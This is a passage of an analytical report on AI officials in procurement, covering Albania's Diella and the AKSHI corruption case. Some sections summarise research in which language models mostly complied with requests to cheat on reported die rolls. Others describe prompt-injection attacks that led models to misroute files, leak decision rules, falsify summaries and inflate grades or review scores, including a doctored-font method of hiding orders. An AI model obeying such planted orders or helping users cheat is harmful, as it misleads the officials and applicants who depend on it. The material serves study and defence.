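AKSHI also runs e-Albania and much of the state's other digital infrastructure, and it answers to the prime minister. In December 2025, three months after Diella became a minister, SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, had AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, placed under house arrest. Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* describes an investigation into 12 tender procedures, mostly for maintaining servers that important state institutions use. Investigators suspected that the bidding companies had dictated the criteria. They questioned about 25 AKSHI officials, most of whom sat on the committees that evaluate bids and review complaints.

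Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) lists eight suspects. Prosecutors accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri (Beqiraj in some reports), of leading a criminal group that decided in advance which bidders would win. They also accuse the two men of money laundering, unlawful deprivation of liberty and using violence against competitors. They suspect Karçanaj and Delibashi of belonging to the group and of violating the equality of bidders. No court has ruled on these allegations.

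The most detailed account of the alleged methods comes from the investigative network BIRN, in Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025). AKSHI could declare a procurement secret or demand that bidders hold a security certificate, which kept most firms out. Prosecutors say it did so without good reason more than once. In a tender for the Civil Aviation Authority, the contractor's staff needed security clearance although neither the data nor the site was classified. The price ceiling was also open to abuse, because officials set it at the average of estimates from several companies that could then bid.

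Agasi's company, EA Solutions, started in September 2023 with about €10 in capital. By the end of that year it had taken in about €2.4 million, 95.7% of it profit. Prosecutors suspect that EA Solutions existed only on paper, to pass money to Agasi from Beqiri's company, Soft & Solution, which often won AKSHI's tenders. In 2024, Soft & Solution made almost €11 million in profit on nearly €18 million of revenue.

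One rival, a businessman, kept appealing. According to the same account, men posing as investigators abducted him on 12 August 2025, drove him to an old road outside Tirana and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw his appeals. Rama presented Diella to the public a month later.

The investigation has grown since. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on work by the reporting network OCCRP, adds an allegation that officials received kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 prosecutors had examined 19 procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later overturned part of that decision.

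Both businessmen were on the run for months. French police arrested Beqiri on 24 July after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant, and Albania sent France its extradition papers in early August, according to *U arrestua teksa po fluturonte me avion privat në Francë* (2026). Albanian police caught Agasi in Durrës on 26 August. Prosecutors then also accused him of passive corruption, meaning taking bribes. His lawyer said they had shown no evidence for it, according to VloraNews' *Biznesmeni pas hekurave! Nga marrëdhënia me Mirlinda Karçanajn, te arratia*.

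The High Court has replaced house arrest for Karçanaj, who no longer runs AKSHI, with a duty to report to the authorities, Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported in July 2026. She must appear twice a month and may not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, which described her as still under investigation on 3 November. The latest news of the case is Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026), which said she reported again two weeks later. IntelliNews noted in August that prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused, and there is no sign of a verdict since.

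### Whether the case implicates Diella

Nothing public suggests that anyone manipulated Diella. IntelliNews reports that the contract to develop it was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no known award that Diella could have distorted. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. The dates count against the strong version of that claim, because much of the alleged scheme was under way well before Diella had a title and apparently worked without one.

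The case does support the critics on a narrower point. If the allegations are true, a criminal group used money, favours and threats to gain influence over the agency that developed Diella. The same people could have influenced the software too, if they had stood to gain from it. A January 2026 *New York Times* article, published in translation by Alfapress, raises the possibility that someone might program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption, or give it inaccurate data. Hoxhaj, a scholar quoted in the article, was somewhat reassured that the government had not interfered with the investigation. SPAK exposed the alleged scheme using human prosecutors, searches and company accounts.

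### Whether an AI evaluator would have stopped the alleged scheme

If Diella had scored AKSHI's bids in 2024, honestly and without error, it would have helped most with the evaluation committees. BIRN describes AKSHI disqualifying cheaper competitors while judging leniently whether the usual winner met the conditions. A model that applied the conditions equally to every bidder would have made this harder, or at least left a score that somebody had to overrule.

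Automated scoring would not have stopped a tailored condition. If the tender documents require a security certificate that only one bidder's staff hold, a model that follows the rules will disqualify everyone else, more consistently than a human would. The result would also look cleaner because no official had touched the scores. To catch this, Diella would have to review the conditions before publication and flag a security clearance requirement on an aviation contract with no classified data. Rama's plan for Diella to supervise technical specifications could therefore matter more than any scoring of bids, provided that AKSHI or the buying agency cannot quietly overrule it.

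The price ceiling is a similar case. A model told to average three quotes will produce an inflated average if all three firms inflate their quotes. It could detect this if it had prices from comparable contracts abroad, but someone has to decide to supply them. If officials can remove a tender from the system by declaring it secret, even an excellent model cannot evaluate it.

Neither a human nor an AI evaluator could have protected the man on the road outside Tirana. Criminals can still threaten the losing bidder, even though Rama is right that they can't threaten Diella. The losing bidder's appeal is one of the few ways a rigged award comes to light.

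### How people behave when a machine does the cheating

Handing a task to a machine may make otherwise honest people more willing to cheat. Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which they reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the basic task, participants saw the roll of a die and reported the number. Higher numbers earned more money, so participants could easily earn a little extra by lying.

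When participants reported the die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. Some wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", and about 75% of them were honest. Others chose example data for the machine to learn from, which led to more cheating than rules did. A last group set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, so they could favour profit without telling the machine to lie. In this group, 12% to 16% were honest.

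The researchers also had people write plain-language instructions for either a human agent or a language model. People did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from the humans. But human agents refused most requests for full cheating, even though obeying would have earned them money, while the models mostly complied. Explicit bans on cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and they worked best when they were specific and appeared in the user's prompt.

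The experiments are more relevant to controllers than to bidders. A minister who wants a friend's firm to win has to ask a human evaluator for something plainly improper, and the evaluator may refuse or go to the police. With an AI evaluator, the same minister could ask for more weight on "proven local delivery", knowing who benefits. Rama treats the human evaluator's fear of prison as a weakness to remove, but that fear was also a reason to refuse. If the best protection is a ban in the prompt, it does little to stop a controller who writes the prompt.

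The numbers support only cautious conclusions. The stakes were small, nobody risked prison, and participants were cheating researchers rather than taxpayers. The language models are several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about vague goals is more likely to hold up, because it concerns people and does not depend on how good the model is.

### Evidence that would tell the two views apart

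Both views could be right. An AI official could well reduce small favours by individual evaluators while making the people who control it more valuable to bribe. On present evidence that seems the most likely outcome, but nobody has measured either effect for a working AI official.

Albania could be the first real test, since it plans to bring AI into procurement step by step. If the government started with some types of contract and left comparable ones for later, researchers could compare prices, delays and the number of new firms that win. If Rama is right, all of these should improve. To test the critics' view, researchers would also need to know who can change Diella's criteria and instructions, and whether firms with ties to those people start to win more often.

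An independent body could also rerun past tenders with the bidders' names swapped. If the evaluator scores the same technical offer higher under one company's name, it is biased towards that company, whether or not anyone intended it. The test would miss a bias triggered by a phrase in the bid itself. It would also miss criteria tailored to one bidder, the method prosecutors say AKSHI's contractors relied on.

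## Adapting anti-corruption rules to AI officials, or refusing AI the office

A government may want AI's help with tenders while accepting that bidders can deceive the system and the people who control it can rig it. It can either redesign its anti-corruption rules to address those weaknesses, or let AI prepare decisions and have people make the final ones.

### Motives and structure

Some anti-corruption tools work on an official's motives. A good salary gives the official more to lose, and the threat of dismissal makes a bribe less tempting. Other tools structure the decision so that even a dishonest official can do little harm, as when an agency publishes its award criteria in advance. *Reducing bureaucratic corruption* (Gans-Morse, Borges and colleagues, 2018), a review of anti-corruption policies, similarly puts rewards and penalties in one category and restructuring bureaucracies in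 another.

The difference between bribing and deceiving an official matters more when the official is an AI system. Anything that makes an official less willing to take a bribe will help, because a bribe needs the official's consent, but a false claim about a safety audit works without anyone's consent. The model gives the wrong score because it treats the claim as true, and no reward or threat can correct a mistake that the model has not detected. This would hold even if future systems turned out to have something like motives.

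Structural tools still work because they change what a bidder can expect to gain. If a contract would bring €500,000 in profit and a false safety claim has a 30% chance of changing the award, the claim is worth €150,000 to the bidder on average. If the town checks every safety claim against its own accident register and catches nine in ten false ones, the chance falls to 3% and the value to €15,000.

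The case for redesigning the rules is therefore that structural safeguards should protect the decision itself, while rules aimed at motives should apply to the people who control the AI, since they still have salaries, relatives and careers.

### Pay, gifts, assets, dismissal and later jobs

Economists argue that good pay should reduce corruption because a well-paid official has more to lose and less need of a bribe, and because the job may attract better candidates. The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption* (Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani, 2026) studies population thresholds at which mayors' salaries in eleven EU countries jump, by about 15% on average. It gives 2.4 million contracts a risk score from 0 to 1, based on warning signs such as a single bidder or a closed procedure. At thresholds where only the salary changed, the score fell from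 about 0.12 to 0.04, though this estimate comes from 165 municipalities. Across all the thresholds, the score fell by only about 5%.

The opposite happened in Ghana after the government doubled police salaries in 2010. *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?*, a research summary from the International Growth Centre, reports that officers then took bribes from truck drivers less often but got 25% to 28% more at each stop, and drivers paid more in total. The government had not stepped up enforcement, so officers were no more likely to lose their better-paid jobs.

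A model has no salary to raise, but the people who edit its instructions do, and decent pay may keep them from selling small favours. Good pay is unlikely to protect a system that scores many tenders, because a firm could afford to offer the person who controls it millions. Klasnja and colleagues cite older theoretical work which found that wages might have to be prohibitively high to deter corruption, and that seems to apply here.

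Gift bans remove the need to decide whether a basketball ticket was a courtesy or a bribe. An AI model can't use a ticket, but a bidder can offer one to the civil servant who sets the model's criteria or to the supplier's engineer who updates it. The engineer works for a private company, so the civil service's gift rules may not apply. A town could close that gap by writing the same ban into its contract with the supplier.

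Asset declarations require officials to list their property, income and business interests, so an investigator can notice, for example, a house that an official could not afford on their salary. An AI model owns nothing, but its controllers can file declarations. It would also help to know who owns the companies behind the system. *Analysis of CoSP11 Adopted Resolutions* (2026), by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups, suggests collecting and publishing the names of the beneficial owners of firms that develop and operate AI systems, meaning the people who ultimately control or profit from them. Such a register might show that one person owns both the firm that maintains the evaluator and a firm that bids. Owners could still hide behind relatives and front companies, as they do now.

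The threat of dismissal deters human officials, and dismissal removes the bad ones. The threat doesn't deter an AI model, though it can still deter the people who control it. A town can remove an AI evaluator that was manipulated by a sentence planted in its input, but every other copy has the same weakness, and a replacement from a different supplier may run on the same underlying model.

Limits on later employment stop officials from doing a firm favours in exchange for a future job there. An AI system can't be offered such a job, but an engineer who leaves the agency for a bidder takes knowledge of the system's exact instructions and perhaps a good idea of which phrases raise a bid's score. A human evaluator's former colleague also knows something of the evaluator's preferences, but in less exact detail. These limits could therefore matter more than before, provided they cover programmers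 and contractors as well as senior officials.

Extending all these rules to controllers would be easier than implementing them. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) puts the average strength of integrity regulations at 63% and their implementation at only 44%.

### Rotation among humans

Staff rotation moves officials between posts before bidders can get to know them. In 1998 the German government ordered it for jobs especially exposed to corruption. Rotation is expensive because people have to learn new work. Nobody had good evidence that it reduced bribery.

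*Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999) tested the idea with students in Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, one player, acting as a firm, could offer another, acting as an official, a bribe of up to nine units of play money. Making an offer cost the firm two units, and the official received triple any bribe accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36, and a crooked one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other participants 3. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

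An official who only calculated payoffs would take the bribe and still decide honestly, since 36 is more than 30. A firm that expected this would offer nothing. Bribery in the game therefore depends on the firm trusting the official to return the favour, which the official may do in the hope of another bribe in the next round.

In an earlier run of the game with fixed pairs, firms offered 2.93 units in bribes on average, and officials made the corrupt choice in 43.3% of rounds. When Abbink matched the players at random in every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 units and corrupt choices fell to 14.3%. Officials were also less likely to make the corrupt choice in return when a firm did offer a bribe.

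In later experiments, staff rotation reduced corruption among officials, but its effect on bribe-giving varied. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that rotation made officials in both countries less likely to deliver what a firm had paid for, but significantly reduced bribe-giving only among the Germans. Fišar and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, found that just as many firms offered bribes under rotation, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer bad decisions.

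Bergin (2023), in *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, reviewed the research on customs services and found that nearly all the support for rotating staff came from economic models and laboratory experiments rather than real offices. One exception is Moldova, whose customs service reported that after it rotated 80% of the staff in Cahul, the office there collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. In Serbia in the 1990s, by contrast, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups, who then knew which officers would be working where.

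### Changing the model between cases

Most effects of rotation in Abbink's game have no counterpart in a language model. The prospect of another bribe in the next round does not motivate a model, and an attacker who plants a sentence in its input does not rely on its goodwill. But rotation could still deny an attacker a fixed target.

Say the town has three models and draws one at random after the bids are in. A contractor has polished a hidden instruction until it works on the first model 60% of the time, but it works on the other two only 5% of the time. Its chance of success is then the average of the three, or about 23%. If the models share a weakness, so that the instruction works 60%, 50% and 50% of the time, the chance is still 53% and the draw has achieved little. (These figures are only an illustration. There seems to be no published test of this kind of rotation as an anti-corruption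 measure.)

Even when the models differ, a bidder can hide three instructions in one bid, each written for a different model. If the instructions do not interfere with one another and each works 60% of the time on its target, the bidder's chance of success is back at 60%. Planting the extra text costs almost nothing, whereas someone bribing human officials would have to pay three bribes for the same coverage. But the extra text also makes the bid easier to catch, which may be the more useful effect of using different models.

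Rotation would probably help least against content substitution. A hidden instruction may exploit a quirk of one model, but a plausible false statement about a safety audit can mislead any model, and only checking it against the official record will expose it.

Where models differ, rotating them would weaken the monopoly of an evaluator that forty towns share. A town would have to use one model for all the bids in a tender, because otherwise the result could depend on which bids went to a strict model and which to a lenient one. It would also have to test three systems instead of one, much as a customs service has to retrain the staff it rotates.

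Rotation may even create business for middlemen. Bergin describes an economic model by Bayar in which officials keep moving, so clients stop building their own connections to them and instead use an intermediary, who spreads the cost over many clients. A consultant who tested phrases on every common AI model and sold the results to bidders would play the same role.

Whoever runs the draw can corrupt it, as happened in Madagascar's main port, Toamasina. Customs software was supposed to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) found that 10% of declarations were not assigned at random, because certain brokers kept getting the same inspectors. Those inspectors cleared the brokers' goods faster and found less fraud. The researchers did not see any bribes, but they concluded that brokers were probably paying IT staff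 or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted. They estimated that the port would have collected 3% more tax if assignment had been random.

The customs service suspended its head of IT and gave the draw to an outside organisation, which almost eliminated the irregular pairings. Within months, IT staff had found a way around this. They apparently kept 7.2% of declarations out of the draw by switching off the trigger that sent them to the outside organisation. A town that rotates models would face the same problem. It would need an outsider to make the draw and someone to compare the tenders received with those drawn. Controllers still have ties that rotation could break, so the town could rotate controllers in the ordinary way.

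### Whistleblowing

*The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,506 people in nine countries played a bribery game. Bribery fell substantially when the game included a "Monitor" who could report and penalise it. The researchers attribute this to the players' belief that the Monitor would expose them.

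Whistleblowers often gain nothing personally from reporting. Graf Lambsdorff and Frank (2010), in *Bribing versus gift-giving*, had students play public servants who received a payment from a business. They could report it, keep the money and do nothing in return, or give the business the contract. Players who cared only about their own earnings would keep the money and never report it, so reporting in this game requires another motive, such as a sense of duty.

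A model can raise an alarm without courage or a sense of duty, and without risking its job. But it may not do so unprompted, as the grading trials by Wanjura and colleagues showed, so the town would have to design the reporting. Ordinary software could compare a file's text layer with what a reader sees on the page, and the model's instructions could require it to list any passage addressed to a machine. The warnings should go to someone outside the purchasing office and lead to questions before any penalty, because hidden text can be an innocent leftover from a template.

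This kind of alarm raises the bidder's risk of getting caught. It is much less useful against controllers, because if one of them changes the weight of a criterion, the model receives what looks like a proper instruction and has nothing to report.

If someone corrupts an AI official, the people who could report it are the supplier's engineers and the ministry's own staff, and there may be very few of them. Any member of a five-person evaluation committee could report corruption, while one administrator may be able to change an AI's scoring rule alone. Replacing the committee also removes people who might refuse a dishonest request, as human agents often did in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Of the older anti-corruption tools, legal protection for whistleblowers may gain the most value when AI systems hold office, as long as it covers private suppliers' employees.

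### The case for refusing AI final authority

A different response is that no AI system should make the final decision, however well the government redesigns its safeguards. On this view, public office includes a duty to answer to people. A contractor who loses the road tender can ask a human evaluator for reasons and challenge them before a review body, and the evaluator can be punished for lying. A model can also produce an explanation, but that explanation is more predicted text and may not describe what led to the score, and the model faces no penalty if it is false.

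The OECD comes close to this position. Its *AI in fighting corruption and promoting public integrity* recommends that humans keep "ultimate authority over sensitive decisions", to preserve fairness, professional judgement and public trust. The OECD also wants experts and laypeople to be able to understand the reasoning behind decisions and to have ways to challenge them. How much authority humans would keep depends largely on which decisions count as sensitive. Contract awards surely do, because they can involve large sums of money.

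The objection that models judge badly will weaken as models improve, and an AI evaluator could in time be fairer than the average committee. The objection that a model cannot be held answerable is more lasting, because even a model that never made a mistake would have nothing that a penalty could take away.

Existing laws differ on who must be answerable. Kazakhstan's company law, which puts SKAI's seat in doubt, requires directors to be human, whereas Spain's Law 40/2015 lets an agency fully automate an act if it names the bodies responsible. The Spanish rule implies that it is enough for an institution to give reasons and pay for mistakes. If so, an AI system could decide alone while the institution answered for its decisions. Those who would refuse AI the office need the stronger claim that an individual must have made the decision and be able to defend it. There is a good practical argument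 for that claim in corruption cases, because an institution cannot go to prison and spreads the cost of its mistakes over taxpayers.

### Signatures on unread files

However, people often sign what they have not read. An officer who approves 60 AI-prepared files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which isn't enough to read a forty-page bid, let alone check it against an accident register. The model is then making the decision, even though the officer signs it.

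Defenders of human authority can answer that the officer's name still matters. Someone who may lose a job over a bad award has a reason to open the suspicious file, and can refuse to sign. This is fair, but naming an officer can also create a scapegoat for manipulation that no one could have uncovered in eight minutes.

To have real authority, the officer who signs therefore needs the original documents, enough time to read them, and the freedom to reject the model's proposal without justifying every departure from it. Spot checks can show whether officers use that freedom. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to look for inconsistencies in benefit claims, and combines human oversight with random audits to guard against staff relying too heavily on the system. A town could go further and add a few files with known errors to the pile,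 to identify any officer who approves them all and so exercises no authority.

To guard against corruption, an AI official's approvals need human review at least as much as its refusals, because bidders and applicants manipulate a system to get approved. Having a human confirm only the refusals helps protect people from the harm a refusal can do, but it leaves the approvals open to manipulation.

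Adapting the rules and refusing AI the office differ less in practice than they seem to. None of the prominent AI systems in public roles decides alone, so a ban on final authority would change little today. It would mainly prevent later steps, such as a fully automated award in Albania or SKAI casting the tie-breaking vote on the Kazakh fund's board. Even under a ban, officers would rely on AI summaries that bidders can manipulate, so the structural safeguards would still be necessary.

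### What the UN and the OECD have said

International bodies have mostly discussed AI as a way to catch corrupt humans. In December 2025, governments met in Doha for the eleventh conference of the parties to the UN Convention against Corruption. UNODC's *UN Anti-Corruption Conference in Doha begins with call to harness AI* (2025) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening session that AI could accelerate corruption or help detect it, and that it needed regulation and accountability.

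The conference ended with the Doha Declaration, in which governments encourage the use of AI to measure corruption risks and help investigators cooperate across borders. John Brandolino, acting head of UNODC, called it "a meaningful step" (UN Information Service, *COSP11, DOHA, 2025*, 2025). Its sponsors included Albania, which had already announced an AI minister, and the United Arab Emirates, which had announced an AI cabinet adviser.

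The declaration contains little about controlling such systems. According to the UNCAC Coalition, it mentions human oversight and stronger regulation only in the preamble, and the operative paragraphs do not ask states to ensure either. Earlier drafts called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in the title and throughout the text, but negotiators removed the phrase, and it now appears only in a footnote that gives the title of an older UN resolution. The coalition also regrets the lack of any commitment to openness about the AI that public bodies buy and use. It recommends public registers of these systems and independent bodies to audit them. The conference's resolutions are not considered legally binding in any case.

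The OECD says more clearly that humans should remain responsible for "oversight and final decisions", but its examples are also mostly tools for detecting possible corruption. Lithuanian investigators use a machine-learning tool to pick out suspicious cases involving EU funds, and the city of Bogotá uses one called VigIA to flag risky contracts. In its longer guidance, the OECD advises integrity bodies to start with low-risk tasks, where mistakes do less harm.

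The UNCAC Coalition's analysis of the declaration mentions no provision that covers an AI official deceived by a bidder. The declaration does ask UNODC to collect examples from member states of AI projects to fight corruption, including unsuccessful ones. The secretariat will report on progress at the next conference, in Uzbekistan.

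## How often manipulated documents change an AI system's decision

Security specialists disagree about whether a language model can safely judge documents written by people with a stake in the result. Pessimists believe vulnerability to manipulation is part of how the models work, and they expect attack success rates to fall for known tricks and rise again whenever someone invents a new one. Optimists expect training and filters to push the rates so low that manipulation is no longer worthwhile. Both expect the best current models to resist crude hidden instructions, so it would be more informative to test new attacks and false facts, and to measure how much defences harm honest applicants.

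### Why the weakness may be permanent

The phrase "inherently confusable deputy" sums up the pessimists' main argument. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a database attack that peaked around 2010 and is now rare because programmers adopted parameterised queries. They write the command in advance with a blank in it, such as "find the customer named ___", and the database determines what the command will do before it processes the name.

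A language model has no separate input for data that it is guaranteed never to treat as instructions. Developers can label a bid as data, train the model to put the operator's instructions first, or scan for suspicious text. These measures make the model less likely to follow an instruction planted in the bid, but they can't rule it out.

David C therefore recommends limiting the damage by using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, whatever the model's output. David C also passes on the rule that while a model processes text from a party, it should have only that party's privileges. Products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether deserve suspicion, and so do filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an order endlessly. An organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without a language model. In May 2026, Britain and four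 allied countries gave related advice on AI agents, which are systems that act through other software, in NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the countries warn against giving agents overly broad access.

Limiting the damage would work well against some attacks on a town. A model that scores bids does not need to edit the accident register or change a supplier's bank details, and if the software blocks those actions, a planted sentence cannot trigger them. The score is harder to protect. A bidder has no right to mark its own bid, so by David C's rule a model reading the bid should not have that right either. The town could then treat the score only as a suggestion for someone to check, which comes close to refusing AI the final decision.

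### The case that defences work

Optimists point to tests in which attacks rarely or never succeeded. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists results for three recent defences on older tests of prompt injection. All three cut the attack success rate from 67% to zero on one test, from 61% to 1% or less on another, and from 28% to zero on a third. Some undefended models also do well. An attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, which took the figures from the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026.

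But the older tests use short texts, usually a few hundred tokens at most, while a bid can run to tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues built tests from long documents, including CVs and scientific papers. In these tests, attacks got past the same three defences 91%, 78% and 45% of the time. Adding harmless text also had an effect, which the researchers could not explain. They ran these trials on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to better models.

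Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse when it operated a computer through the screen, where a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten, so attacks must have nearly always failed on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. A bidder gets only one attempt per tender, but one who knows which model the town uses can practise on it beforehand.

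### The municipal aid assistant

The experiment closest to public office is by Cisneros-González and colleagues, who tested an AI assistant that prepares files for a human officer. The assistant summarised each file, extracted the key data, sent the file to the right department and checked it against the eligibility rules. The researchers took these rules from three real municipal aid schemes: a housing allowance for young people, a digitalisation grant for small businesses and emergency social aid. In August 2026 they ran the assistant on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small. All four are among their makers' cheaper models, which an administration with thousands of files might well choose.

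Each attack started with an applicant who did not qualify. The researchers tried six goals, listed in the table below, and five routes, from visible free text to hidden metadata. They worded each attack in five ways, for example as a blunt order or a message from someone in authority. Testing every combination with five defence settings and four models took 3,000 trials.

One setting had no defence. "Marking" put a special marker between the words of the applicant's text to show that it was untrusted. "Delimiting" enclosed that text and told the model to rank the office's instructions above it. A filter checked the applicant's text for commands before the model saw it. The last setting used all three defences. The researchers also ran 1,000 trials with honest files to measure how much the defences interfered with handling them.

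| Result, in % | No defence | Marking | Delimiting | Filter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File sent to the wrong place | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| False payment or contact details inserted | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Internal decision rules revealed | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Summary falsified | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Unmet requirement marked as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Unqualified applicant proposed for aid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
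| **All attacks** | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| **Honest files handled correctly** | 80.5 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 59.0 |

With all the defences in place, the overall attack success rate fell from 15.8% to 2.3%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the first three goals. Someone who wants aid without qualifying for it would mainly pursue the other three: a false summary, a requirement wrongly marked as met, or a proposal to pay. The defences made no measurable difference to those attacks, which succeeded 14 times in 300 without any defence and 12 times in 300 with all of them. However, these attacks seldom worked even without defences, and the models almost never proposed aid for an unqualified applicant.

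The full set of defences also reduced correct handling of honest applicants' files from 80.5% to 59.0%. The markers caused this drop, since the other two defences reduced accuracy little or not at all. The filter alone cut attacks to 5.3% without reducing accuracy. The accuracy measure is strict, because one wrong entry on a checklist makes the whole file count as wrong, but an office would still need a good reason to add the markers.

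The most successful attacks were not the most harmful. The researchers rated potential harm from 0 to 4, assuming that the officer acted on the manipulated output. Sending a file to the wrong place scored 1 on average, while false payment details and leaked decision rules both scored 4. The leaked rules could help later applicants write better false claims.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the defences. Overall, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the most robust model and 15.1% against the weakest. Attacks in visible free text worked 12.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for hidden text and metadata. An office that checks only for hidden text, such as white letters on a white page, would therefore miss the attacks that work more often.

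### False facts in place of orders

The filter cut wrong routing from 38% to 2% but left falsified summaries at 8%. Falsified summaries stayed between 3% and 8% across all five settings. The researchers read the successful cases and found that most involved a plausible number, such as a lower income or a longer period of registration in the town, which the model reported as the declared figure. When the attacker instead ordered the model to alter the record, the attack usually failed or the summary mentioned a discrepancy.

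This is content substitution. A filter misses it because an income figure belongs in an aid application, unlike an order to archive the file. To reject the false figure, the system has to give the official form priority over an attachment, but none of the defences checked where a figure came from. Cisneros-González and colleagues call this a "provenance gap". They suggest using ordinary software to compare every figure in the summary with the official fields. They have not tested the idea, and it would help less with a claim like "ten years of experience in road resurfacing", for which the town may have no official field.

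The assistant was a prototype that received plain text instead of real PDF files, and no officer used it. The attacks came from a fixed list, whereas a real attacker could adapt. Each combination of goal and defence had only 100 trials, so a measured rate of 8% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Another language model judged whether attacks on summaries had succeeded, and it counted some accurate summaries as falsified, so the researchers treat their figure for summaries as an upper limit. They treat the provenance gap as a hypothesis.

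Job applicants' behaviour is consistent with this. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the study that Nordqvist and Mintz discussed, examined 200,000 CVs and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for hidden text. Some dated from 2019, when applicants were already hiding keywords to fool simpler software. In the dataset that covers the whole period, the rate rose from between 0.6% and 0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% that year, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

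Two existing detectors that look for commands found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs in a test set. The researchers did much better by checking for text that software can extract but a reader cannot see, and they estimate that 86% of the CVs flagged this way were real cases. They did not count lies in visible text or examine whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

Planted instructions seem much rarer on the open web, which matters for systems that fetch pages before they decide. Khodayari and Acharya (2026) checked 1.2 billion addresses for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* and found planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. This low rate offers little reassurance if a bidder writes the page that the town's system will fetch.

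### Grading and peer review

Grading essays resembles scoring bids because the model has to turn a long text into a number. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) includes a small test of prompt injection in this public task. A single planted sentence raised essay marks by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with a maximum increase of 16. The grading prompt had no protection against injection.

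In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review papers submitted to a 2024 machine learning conference. Adding two sentences that called each paper really good and asked for high scores raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate from 54% to 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 94% to 100%. Sentences asking for low scores reduced both rates to zero. DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 were barely affected, but they also repeatedly gave scores that were not on the scale. Keuper speculates that following instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate.

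The grading trials by Wanjura and colleagues, from April 2026, were much more reassuring. Across about 40,000 trials on 144 student and research papers, a planted order to give full marks raised the scores given by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by only 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with nearly 20 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception among the newer models, because its scores for the longer papers rose by more than 10 points when the order was a long paragraph at the beginning or in the middle.

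A doctored font can hide an order to an AI system better than white text can. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a font that showed a person words such as "copyright information" where software extracted an order to write a positive review. They tested 12 models on 898 papers, and the order raised a substantial share of weak papers to scores good enough for acceptance, though some model families resisted far better than others. A town could defend itself by turning each page into an image and having software read the image. Keuper found that software of this kind ignored white and tiny text, and it should also ignore an order hidden by a doctored font.

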